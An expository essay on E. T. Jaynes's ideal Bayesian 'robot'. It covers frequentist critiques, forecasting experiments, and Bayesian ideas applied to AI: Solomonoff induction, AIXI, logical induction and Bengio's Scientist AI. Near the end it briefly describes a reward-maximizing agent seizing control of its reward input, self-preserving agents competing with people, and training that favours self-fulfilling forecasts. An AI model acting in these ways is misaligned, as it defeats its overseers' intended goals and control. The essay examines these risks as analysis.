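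In Jaynes's widget example, after four defective widgets in a row, the robot gave a 62 percent probability that the box came from the bad machine. Someone who ignores the prior odds of 1 to 10 and counts only the four doublings of the odds says 94 percent. Among randomly chosen boxes that begin with four defective widgets, 62 percent come from the bad machine. The robot's score therefore averages −0.96 bits and that person's averages −1.63. No other fixed answer has a higher average score than the robot's, however someone arrives at it.

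This result depends on the prior. Suppose the robot's prior is wrong and half the boxes actually come from the bad machine. Then 94 percent is correct, and the person who ignored the prior averages −0.32 bits against the robot's −0.74. As vae points out, the robot has the best expected score when its own prior defines the expectation, but it may not be closest to the truth. This weakens the comparison with Carnot, because two engineers with thermometers will agree on an engine's limit, while two reasoners with different priors may each calculate that the other is falling short. Jaynes would answer that the same information should lead to the same prior, but he had no general method for finding it.

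### Fifteen particles

In their review, Refsgaard and his co-author retell one of Jaynes's examples, which shows what a reasoner can lose by leaving out background knowledge. A radioactive source emits 100 particles a second on average, with a standard deviation of 10 (a Poisson distribution). A detector catches each particle with probability 0.1, and in one second it counts 15. The problem is to estimate how many particles the source emitted in that second.

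The method of maximum likelihood picks the number that makes the observed count most probable. If the source emitted n particles, the probability of counting 15 is

C(n, 15) × 0.1^15 × 0.9^(n−15)

where C(n, 15) is the number of ways to choose 15 particles out of n. Going from n − 1 to n multiplies this probability by 0.9n/(n − 15), which stays above 1 until n reaches 150. The estimate is 150 (149 does equally well).

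The robot also uses what it knows about the source. On average the detector catches 10 particles a second and misses 90, and for a Poisson source the number caught carries no information about the number missed. The robot therefore expects the source to have emitted 15 + 90 = 105 particles. An emission of 150 would be five standard deviations above average. If the source emitted about 100, a count of 15 is less than two standard deviations high, so a much better explanation is that the detector happened to catch more than its usual share.

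The emissions have a known long-run distribution, which a frequentist can use too, and an ordinary regression of emissions on counts also gives 105. The large gap between 150 and 105 therefore doesn't show that frequentists get this problem wrong, and the reviewers acknowledge a risk of being unfair to maximum likelihood. The two schools disagree when nobody knows the source's average and there are no frequencies to supply it. The robot then needs a prior for the average, and its answer depends on which prior it has.

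### The frequentist reply

Jacob Steinhardt, who works on machine learning, was once convinced that Bayesian methods were superior. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), he attacks the usual proofs of that view. One is the Dutch book argument, which shows that if your degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer you bets that each look fair to you but together guarantee a loss. Steinhardt cares more about whether his beliefs match reality than whether they are consistent with one another. To illustrate, he imagines telling a trader, whose program is about to earn thousands of dollars, to stop and check that no subset of the trades loses money.

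Another proof, the complete class theorem, shows roughly that for any non-Bayesian method, some Bayesian method does at least as well in every possible world. Steinhardt objects that the theorem doesn't identify which Bayesian method to use, and that many are terrible. A forecaster who answers "7" to every question, whatever the data, is a Bayesian whose prior is certain of 7. No method beats this forecaster in every world, because none does better in the world where the answer is 7.

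His main alternative is online learning. A gambler hears the bets of N people before each horse race. The gambler gives everyone equal weight at first, follows one person chosen at random in proportion to the weights, and after each race cuts the weights of those who lost, with larger cuts for larger losses. In a standard version, where nobody can lose more than 1 unit per race, the gambler's expected average loss over T races exceeds that of the best person by at most

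√(ln N / 2T)

With a billion people to follow, the excess is at most about 0.10 units per race after 1,000 races and 0.01 after 100,000. This guarantee holds however the horses run, even if an opponent arranges the results. The gambler may still do badly, because even the best of a billion ignorant people may lose money.

Steinhardt notes that this reweighting is the same as Bayesian updating when the penalty is the logarithmic score. It differs from Bayesian updating under other penalties. A supporter of Yudkowsky can cite the logarithmic case as an example of hidden Bayesian structure, but the initial weights are only a starting point for the method, and the guarantee holds whether or not anyone believes them.

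Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Bayesianism is a background theory, not a collection of algorithms, and that when a frequentist algorithm works there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. Steinhardt answered that he had started with the same view but gradually found it less productive than others. They were partly arguing about different things, since Steinhardt wanted to know which methods to use and Yudkowsky was making a claim about why methods work. That claim is hard to test, because once someone else has found a method that works, a Bayesian can often find a prior that explains why.

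The lasso, a popular form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, illustrates the problem. It seems to have a Bayesian explanation because its answer is the peak of a posterior for a certain prior, but a reasoner who held that prior would give zero probability to any coefficient being exactly zero. vae quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, himself a Bayesian, who says that the peak is often a poor summary of the posterior in problems with many variables, and that some of the lasso's useful properties come from taking the peak.

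*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025) makes the same complaint about the Carnot comparison, which implies that no non-Bayesian method could match the ideal. A good reasoner should get closer to the truth as data accumulate, and its 95 percent intervals should contain the right answer 95 percent of the time. A perfectly coherent Bayesian can fail to do either. In problems with infinitely many unknowns, some priors never lead to the truth, however much data arrives. Every coherent Bayesian also expects to be well calibrated, even one who is badly wrong. Conformal prediction, a frequentist method, sets the width of its intervals from the sizes of past errors. It achieves the promised coverage, on average, without a correct model, provided that new cases resemble the old ones.

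A defender can fairly reply that coverage is only one goal, and that an interval can have the right coverage on average while being plainly wrong in a particular case. But then the robot is ideal only by some measures, and the 2018 essay doesn't justify choosing those measures over the critics'.

### Whether imitation helps

Someone could accept the robot as an ideal and still doubt that people should copy it. Yudkowsky's own example in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* supports this doubt. A maze has a shortest path, but a walker with a poor memory may do best to keep one hand on the left wall. Suppose the maze's owner truthfully says that the shortest path turns right at the next junction. The walker should still go left, because someone who leaves the wall even once can end up circling a detached block of walls forever. Yudkowsky thinks the shortest path still matters, because it shows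 there is room for a better method, such as a mapping app.

Reasoning with probabilities can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone judging the widget boxes ignores the prior odds and also gives the evidence only half its weight in decibels. Four defective widgets provide 12 decibels of evidence, but this person counts 6, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If a lesson on likelihood ratios corrects only the second mistake, the person's answer rises to 94 percent. The robot's answer is 62 percent, so the person now weighs the evidence as the robot does but gives a less accurate answer than before.

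Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, makes a broader case in *Against strong bayesianism* (2020). In an invented dialogue, Bob advises Alice to think more like an ideal Bayesian, and she takes him literally. An ideal Bayesian doesn't update on old evidence, because it has already worked out everything that evidence implies, so Alice proposes to ignore old evidence too. It considers every hypothesis, so she asks how much time she should spend on the hypothesis that an evil demon is deceiving her. It gains nothing by making predictions in advance, so she proposes to stop testing her ideas that way. Bob rejects each suggestion as silly for a person with limited time and ordinary biases. Ngo concludes that people are using common sense to decide which features of the ideal to copy, and that advice such as starting from base rates would be better justified on its own merits.

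A commenter replied that studying optics doesn't sharpen your eyesight, but it can help you work out that a line that looks bent is really straight. This analogy works when people know what the distortion is, as with the policeman who forgets to consider how often innocent men climb out of windows, but it doesn't help with Alice's problem of choosing which features to imitate.

Scott Alexander's *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"* (2013) makes a more modest case for Bayesianism, which he values for treating all knowledge as partial and for putting numbers on beliefs. Those numbers make calibration tests and prediction markets possible. A person can do all of this without approximating the robot. Ngo also thinks proper scoring rules are useful.

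In a later essay, *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo (2024) goes further and questions the ideal itself. He objects to the requirement that every proposition be either true or false. If someone asks whether there is water in the refrigerator, "yes, in the cells of the eggplant" is true in one sense but useless. "The Earth is a sphere" is nearly true, but it implies that there are no mountains. Ngo thinks people reason mostly with models that are more or less accurate, and that the hard part of science is building them. In Bayesian terms, one bit of evidence halves the space of possibilities. He argues that if every physicist with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed a single bit, they would have reconciled quantum theory with gravity many times over.

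The most popular reply, by the LessWrong user johnswentworth, accepts the examples but not the proposed solution. If someone says a shop is "500 meters away," the error is a distance rather than a degree of truth, and a Bayesian can assign probabilities to different distances. He adds that in "Jaynes-style Bayesianism," a proposition has meaning only within a model, which can include what the speaker probably meant. This answers the point about vagueness fairly well. It doesn't explain where models come from, and johnswentworth agrees that Bayesianism offers almost no account of that. Jaynes himself had said that some scientific problems never reach the stage where Bayes' theorem applies.

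A comment on Ngo's follow-up, *Towards a formal scientific epistemology*, adds that scientists develop their hypotheses in pieces. For example, the conservation of energy doesn't predict tritium's half-life, so a Bayesian who measures that half-life can't calculate a likelihood from the law without combining it with a theory of the nucleus.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Experiments on forecasters give some idea of what training in probability does for people. From 2011, American intelligence agencies sponsored a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events abroad. One research team trained a randomly chosen group of its volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. In 2014 Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported that, over the first two years, the training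 improved volunteers' calibration and made them better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported results from four years. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better than the control group's, a substantial improvement for training that took less than an hour. The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and a 10 percent improvement would turn 0.20 into 0.18. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained group was simply more able.

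The experiments can't show that Bayesian calculation caused the improvement, because the researchers did not test the parts of the training separately. In later years, the training also included advice on reviewing past forecasts and understanding political institutions. Frequentists also use base rates and averages. To isolate the effect of Bayes' theorem, researchers would have to teach two groups the same habits and teach only one of them to calculate with likelihood ratios.

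## The robot as a model for artificial minds

### Jaynes on computers and AI

Jaynes introduced the robot as an imaginary being, but he also thought that people were already building it. At the end of his first chapter, he calls the robot "quite literally real," because computers now perform almost every nontrivial probability calculation. In his view, whoever programs such a computer designs part of a robot's brain, whether or not they think of it that way. He adds that very few of these programs satisfy all his desiderata, and that most use makeshift rules that work only in a limited area.

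Jaynes's robot is supposed to reason about any clearly stated question. Real Bayesian programs have a narrower scope. For example, a program that analyzes a drug trial works with a model, a set of hypotheses and priors that a statistician chose.

In the same chapter, Jaynes considers computers safer agents than people for certain tasks because they don't get confused by emotion, get bored with long problems or pursue hidden motives opposed to ours. He doesn't argue for these claims, though they were true of the programs he knew, which had no motives.

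In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) argued that artificial intelligence research had stagnated because it ignored Bayesian methods. Peter Cheeseman had argued in 1988 that the field needed Bayesian inference, and twenty-six critics had responded. One objected that Bayesian methods don't tell anyone how to create hypotheses. Jaynes answered that no other methods do either, and that the complaint was like criticizing a computer "because it will not push its own buttons." He thought people should choose the problem to which the theory is applied, and asked whether anybody would want it otherwise. But choosing a problem is different from thinking of its possible solutions. A doctor can tell the robot which patient to diagnose and still want it to suggest a disease she has overlooked.

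Jaynes had a stronger argument about "confidence factors," scores from 0 to 100 for how certain a program's conclusion is. In an article, Dan Shafer listed three popular ways to combine the scores of two propositions: take the smaller one, multiply them or average them. A program called GURU offered seven. Jaynes pointed out that such scores represent plausibility by real numbers, so Cox's theorem applies to them. In Shafer's example, a patient has a fever if his temperature is above 101 and he has been resting for an hour. Evidence that the patient has been exercising hard should raise the score for a high temperature, so the program needs a score for one proposition given the other, which none of the three methods uses.

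The omission produces absurd results. Suppose a program gives 50 to "the patient has a fever" and 50 to "the patient has no fever." Taking the smaller score or the average gives the combination a score of 50, and multiplying gives it 25 on the same scale, although the two statements can't both be true.

Jaynes claimed that any method not equivalent to the product rule becomes inconsistent with more than two propositions, which slightly misdescribes the error. Taking the smallest score gives the same answer however one groups three propositions, so it satisfies the associativity equation. It fails a different requirement, because raising the larger of two scores leaves the result unchanged.

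He predicted that AI would "continue to stumble about" until researchers accepted Bayesian probability. They did adopt probabilistic methods widely in the following decades. But developers train the language models behind today's chatbots by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the models predict text better, usually as measured by the logarithmic score. The models don't keep a list of hypotheses and update it by Bayes' theorem. Jaynes was right that AI would need probabilities, but the field made great progress without the explicit Bayesian reasoning he thought essential.

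### Inference and action

The robot infers but does not act. After four defective widgets, it assigns a probability of 62 percent that the box came from the bad machine, but this does not determine whether to ship the box. Jaynes introduces goals only in chapters 13 and 14, through decision theory. A loss function measures how bad each action would be under each hypothesis, and the decision maker picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

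Suppose shipping a box from the bad machine costs $100 in refunds, and scrapping a box from a good machine wastes $200. The expected loss is about $62 for shipping and $77 for scrapping, so the factory should ship the box. If scrapping a good box wastes only $50, the expected loss from scrapping falls to about $19, and the factory should scrap it. The probability that the box came from the bad machine is the same in both cases. Two robots with the same information must agree on that probability, but they may recommend opposite actions if they have different loss functions, and the desiderata give no basis for choosing between them.

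The LessWrong post *We Are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions* quotes a passage in which Jaynes applies this distinction to society. People with similar priors get along well, he writes, but people get along better when their loss functions differ. The claim about loss functions is plausible for two travelers who both want the last seat on a plane, or for a buyer and a seller who value the same goods differently, but it is wrong about two doctors who both want the same patient to live. It would also be a poor guide to machines, since a machine whose loss function ignored human lives would have different goals from ours, and that difference would not make it easier to live with.

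The distinction between inference and action also affects how one should test a language model. A model that doesn't know a fact can guess or decline to answer. Suppose its best guess has a 30 percent chance of being right. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one has no penalty, guessing is better. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing loses 0.4 points on average, and declining is better. How often a model guesses therefore depends partly on the scoring, and a model that always declined would never guess wrongly, even if its probabilities were incoherent.

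To test coherence, a researcher has to ask the model for probabilities. If it gives 70 percent for rain tomorrow in one conversation and 40 percent for no rain in another, it has broken the sum rule. To test updating, the researcher can describe the widget boxes and check whether the model's answer after four defective widgets is close to 62 percent. A model could pass both tests and still forecast the weather badly, because the rules only connect probabilities to one another.

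### Where the hypotheses come from

The robot can't discover an explanation that is missing from its hypothesis space. Jaynes warned in his preface that no amount of new data can remove a false premise from a model that nobody questions. His example was a toxicology model in which the harm a substance does is proportional to the dose. Under that model, tests with enormous doses imply some harm from tiny ones, even if the body breaks down small amounts completely. A robot that has only this model will never find the safe threshold, because the model doesn't allow for one.

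Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed a remedy in the 1960s that includes every hypothesis a computer could run. In Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis is a program that prints a sequence of observations, coded as zeros and ones. A program L bits long has a prior weight of 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves the weight. No program is the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. The method discards every program that contradicts the observations so far and predicts the next observation from the weights of the remaining programs.

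Suppose the observations so far are 0101010101 and only two programs remain. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever. The other is 15 bits long, alternates for ten digits and then prints only ones. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−15), a ratio of 32 to 1, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97 percent.

If a 100-bit program generates the true sequence, the method gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100) from that program alone, however long the sequence runs. Its total penalty under the logarithmic score therefore can't exceed 100 bits. The method may make some confident mistakes early on, but only a limited number.

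Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction as a theoretical limit in his story *That Alien Message*. The stars begin to flicker one at a time, sending one bit a second to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. After about six weeks and 4,194,304 bits, the flickering stops for ten years. The message is a series of pictures. From the first few, people work out much of the physics of a universe with five spatial dimensions. Yudkowsky's point is that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

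The webcam could do little to support that hypothesis. For an apple near the ground, the corrections that general relativity makes to Newton's theory are smaller than one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect. The images would be about equally probable under both theories, so the case for general relativity would have to rest on its prior weight. The story supports Yudkowsky's point that a limit on what can be learned from data may be far above human performance, but it leaves out the computation the search would require. He acknowledges that taking Solomonoff induction literally would mean simulating every computable being.

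No computer can carry out the method exactly. It would have to determine which programs will eventually print the observed sequence and which will run forever without doing so, and Turing proved that no program can answer such questions in general. A computer can approximate the method by running every program of up to n bits for n steps and then increasing n. This fits Jaynes's policy of accepting infinite sets only as well-behaved limits of finite ones, but there is no general way to tell how close the calculation is to the limit.

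The weights also depend on the programming language. A hypothesis that takes 10 bits in one language may take 60 in another. The difference can't exceed the length of a program that translates between the two languages, so enough data will outweigh it. Until then, two robots with the same observations can disagree, which Jaynes's desideratum IIIc was supposed to prevent.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, adds actions and rewards. It compares policies, rules that choose each action in light of everything that has happened so far. The value of a policy π is

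V(π) = Σ 2^(−L(q)) × R(π, q)

where the sum covers every program q that fits the history so far, L(q) is the length of q, and R(π, q) is the total reward, up to some fixed time, if q describes the environment and AIXI follows π. AIXI chooses the policy with the highest value.

AIXI's weights come from Solomonoff induction and involve no preferences. The goal enters when AIXI maximizes the reward, R. This can have unwelcome results because the reward is only a number that arrives through an input. If taking control of that input would yield a higher number than doing the intended task, taking control scores higher under the formula.

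### The cost of consistency

Even with a short list of propositions, the robot would need a great deal of computation. As Jaynes notes in his first chapter, n propositions divide the possibilities into 2^n basic cases, according to which are true and which are false. Five propositions make 32 cases, 30 make more than a billion, and 300 make more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Without further assumptions, the robot needs a probability for every case.

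Programmers can reduce the number of probabilities needed by assuming that most propositions don't affect one another directly. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which propositions depend directly on which others. If each of 30 propositions depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 240 probabilities. These fit easily in memory, but calculating with them can still take too long.

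The difficulty arises even without any evidence. The robot must give a contradiction a probability of zero, so it has to recognize contradictions. For a long statement built from "and," "or" and "not," it must decide whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to the parts makes the whole statement true. Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem. Nobody has found a method that solves every case quickly, and such a method would also provide fast methods for thousands of other hard problems.

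The difficulty of exact calculation weakens the argument from the robot to a practical machine. It doesn't rule out Bayesian programs, because approximate methods work well on many large problems. But Jaynes's theorem applies to a reasoner that gets the same answer by every valid route. A program that takes shortcuts may get different answers by different routes, and the theorem doesn't determine which inconsistencies the program should tolerate.

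### Unproved mathematics

Nobody has computed the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, and most people would give a probability of 1/10 to the proposition that it is a 7. The robot can't, because the digit follows from the definition of pi, so it must assign 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. By its standards, 1/10 is as bad an answer here as it would be for "2 + 2 = 4." This is the problem of logical omniscience. The rules require a reasoner that already knows every consequence of its premises.

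Jaynes nearly raises the problem in his first chapter. His "most primitive axiom" is that if two propositions must be either both true or both false, the robot has to find them equally plausible. He writes that proving two propositions are equivalent may take immense mathematical labor, but that how someone establishes it doesn't matter from the standpoint of logic. But a working reasoner also needs probabilities before the proof is finished.

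Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their 2016 paper, *Logical Induction*, proposes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises the probabilities day by day as a theorem prover produces new proofs.

The idea comes from trading. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell. The logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can earn unlimited profits. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

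Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares at 15 cents in statements that each say a different distant digit of pi is a 7, and one in ten of these statements is true. A trader who keeps selling the shares receives 15 cents for each and eventually pays out 10 cents on average. The trader's total profit would grow without limit, so the criterion rules out such prices. If no efficient trader can find a better pattern in the digits, the prices have to approach 10 cents. The reasoner arrives at the ordinary person's answer without computing the digits.

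Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, so a market that paid only on proof would price provability instead of truth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the method avoids this by valuing a trader's shares in every "world," meaning every way of labeling statements true or false that is consistent with the logical connectives and the proofs so far. If the prover has shown that P and Q can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most $1 together. One share in P and one in not-P are worth exactly $1 together in every world, even if nobody ever proves either. A trader who could always buy that pair for 90 cents would make 10 cents each time without risk, so the two prices must eventually add up to $1, as the sum rule requires.

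This criterion guarantees that if one statement implies another, the first can't have a higher limiting probability than the second. It also guarantees that reasoners who meet it learn to trust their future probabilities more than their current ones. According to Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, these reasoners learn to predict patterns in the theorem prover's results before the proofs arrive.

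These are long-run guarantees. The criterion doesn't limit how bad the prices may be on a particular day, and an efficient trader may win a million dollars from the reasoner as long as its total winnings have some upper limit. This is much weaker than the Dutch book standard, which rules out every guaranteed loss, and that is why an algorithm can meet the criterion, though not a fast one. The criterion also lacks Jaynes's uniqueness, since two reasoners can both meet it and give different probabilities for the same digit today.

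### Remembering the strength of the evidence

A robot with limited memory can't store every observation. If it keeps only its current probability for each proposition, it loses information that it will need later. Suppose it gives heads a probability of 1/2 both for a coin that landed heads in about half of a thousand tosses and for an untossed bent coin. Seeing one head should hardly change the first probability but should change the second a good deal.

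Jaynes deals with this in chapter 18, in a section called "Memory storage for old robots." For a proposition A, such as "the next toss is heads," he introduces new propositions A_p. To accept A_p is to give A the probability p whatever other evidence one has:

P(A|A_p E) = p

The robot then spreads its probability over the possible values of p. Its probability for A is the average of p, weighted by the density (A_p|E):

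P(A|E) = ∫ p (A_p|E) dp, for p from 0 to 1

The Beta(a, b) densities are convenient for coins. Each is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1) and has the average a/(a + b). Each head adds 1 to a, and each tail adds 1 to b. If Beta(500, 500) represents the well-tested coin, one more head moves the probability of heads from 0.5 to 501/1001, or about 0.5005. If the flat density Beta(1, 1) represents the untested coin, one head moves it from 0.5 to 2/3. After ten heads in a row, the probability is about 0.505 for the well-tested coin and 0.917 for the untested one.

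The robot now needs to remember only a and b. This partly answers the complaint that a single number can't distinguish a well-tested coin from an untested one. The robot still gives each proposition one probability, but it considers many propositions about the coin, and their probabilities together show how firm its opinion is. Statisticians use the same mathematics when they put a distribution on an unknown parameter. A person who answers "between 0.3 and 0.8" may still object, because the robot needs an exact density over that range.

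The compression also discards the order of the tosses. A coin that alternated between heads and tails for a thousand tosses would leave the same counts as one that landed heads 500 times in no particular order. Someone who saw the whole record would be almost sure of the next toss, but the robot, with only the counts, would assign heads a probability of 1/2. The counts are an adequate summary only if the order doesn't matter, and the robot must decide whether it does before discarding the record.

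### A reasoner without goals

Jaynes could assume that computers had no hidden motives. Developers now build AI agents, systems that pursue goals through many steps, so they would have to choose to build a reasoner without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors argue for building one. They say that selection favors agents that preserve themselves, and that powerful agents of this kind would compete with people.

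Their alternative, Scientist AI, has two main parts. A world model generates causal theories to explain observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both are Bayesian and are meant to express uncertainty in calibrated probabilities, to guard against overconfidence. They define agency by general intelligence, goals and the means to act, and they aim to keep only the intelligence. This is close to Jaynes's division between inference and decision, except that the machine also creates hypotheses, which Jaynes left to his robot's users.

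One weakness is that users could easily add the missing parts. Suppose someone asks the machine how much money each of a thousand possible actions would make, and a short program then carries out the most profitable one. The combination is an agent built much like AIXI, in which a reasoner provides probabilities and a separate step picks the best action. The designers outline ways to keep agentic behavior from emerging unexpectedly, but to stop people from adding it on purpose, they would have to control who can use the machine and for what.

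A machine that only answers questions can also affect the world. If it publicly forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. Training that rewards accurate forecasts could then favor forecasts that make themselves true, even if nobody gave the machine a goal. Its users could ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, and score the machine only on forecasts they had kept secret. That would remove the incentive in those cases, but people can't keep the forecasts they most want to use secret.

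The hardest objection is that a practical Scientist AI may not share the exact Bayesian reasoner's lack of goals. The exact reasoner has no goals because its equations contain none, but a practical system would have to approximate the calculations, probably with a large neural network trained on data. A network that gives nearly the right answers in training may work by different principles, so its developers would need evidence about the trained system itself before relying on it to have no goals.
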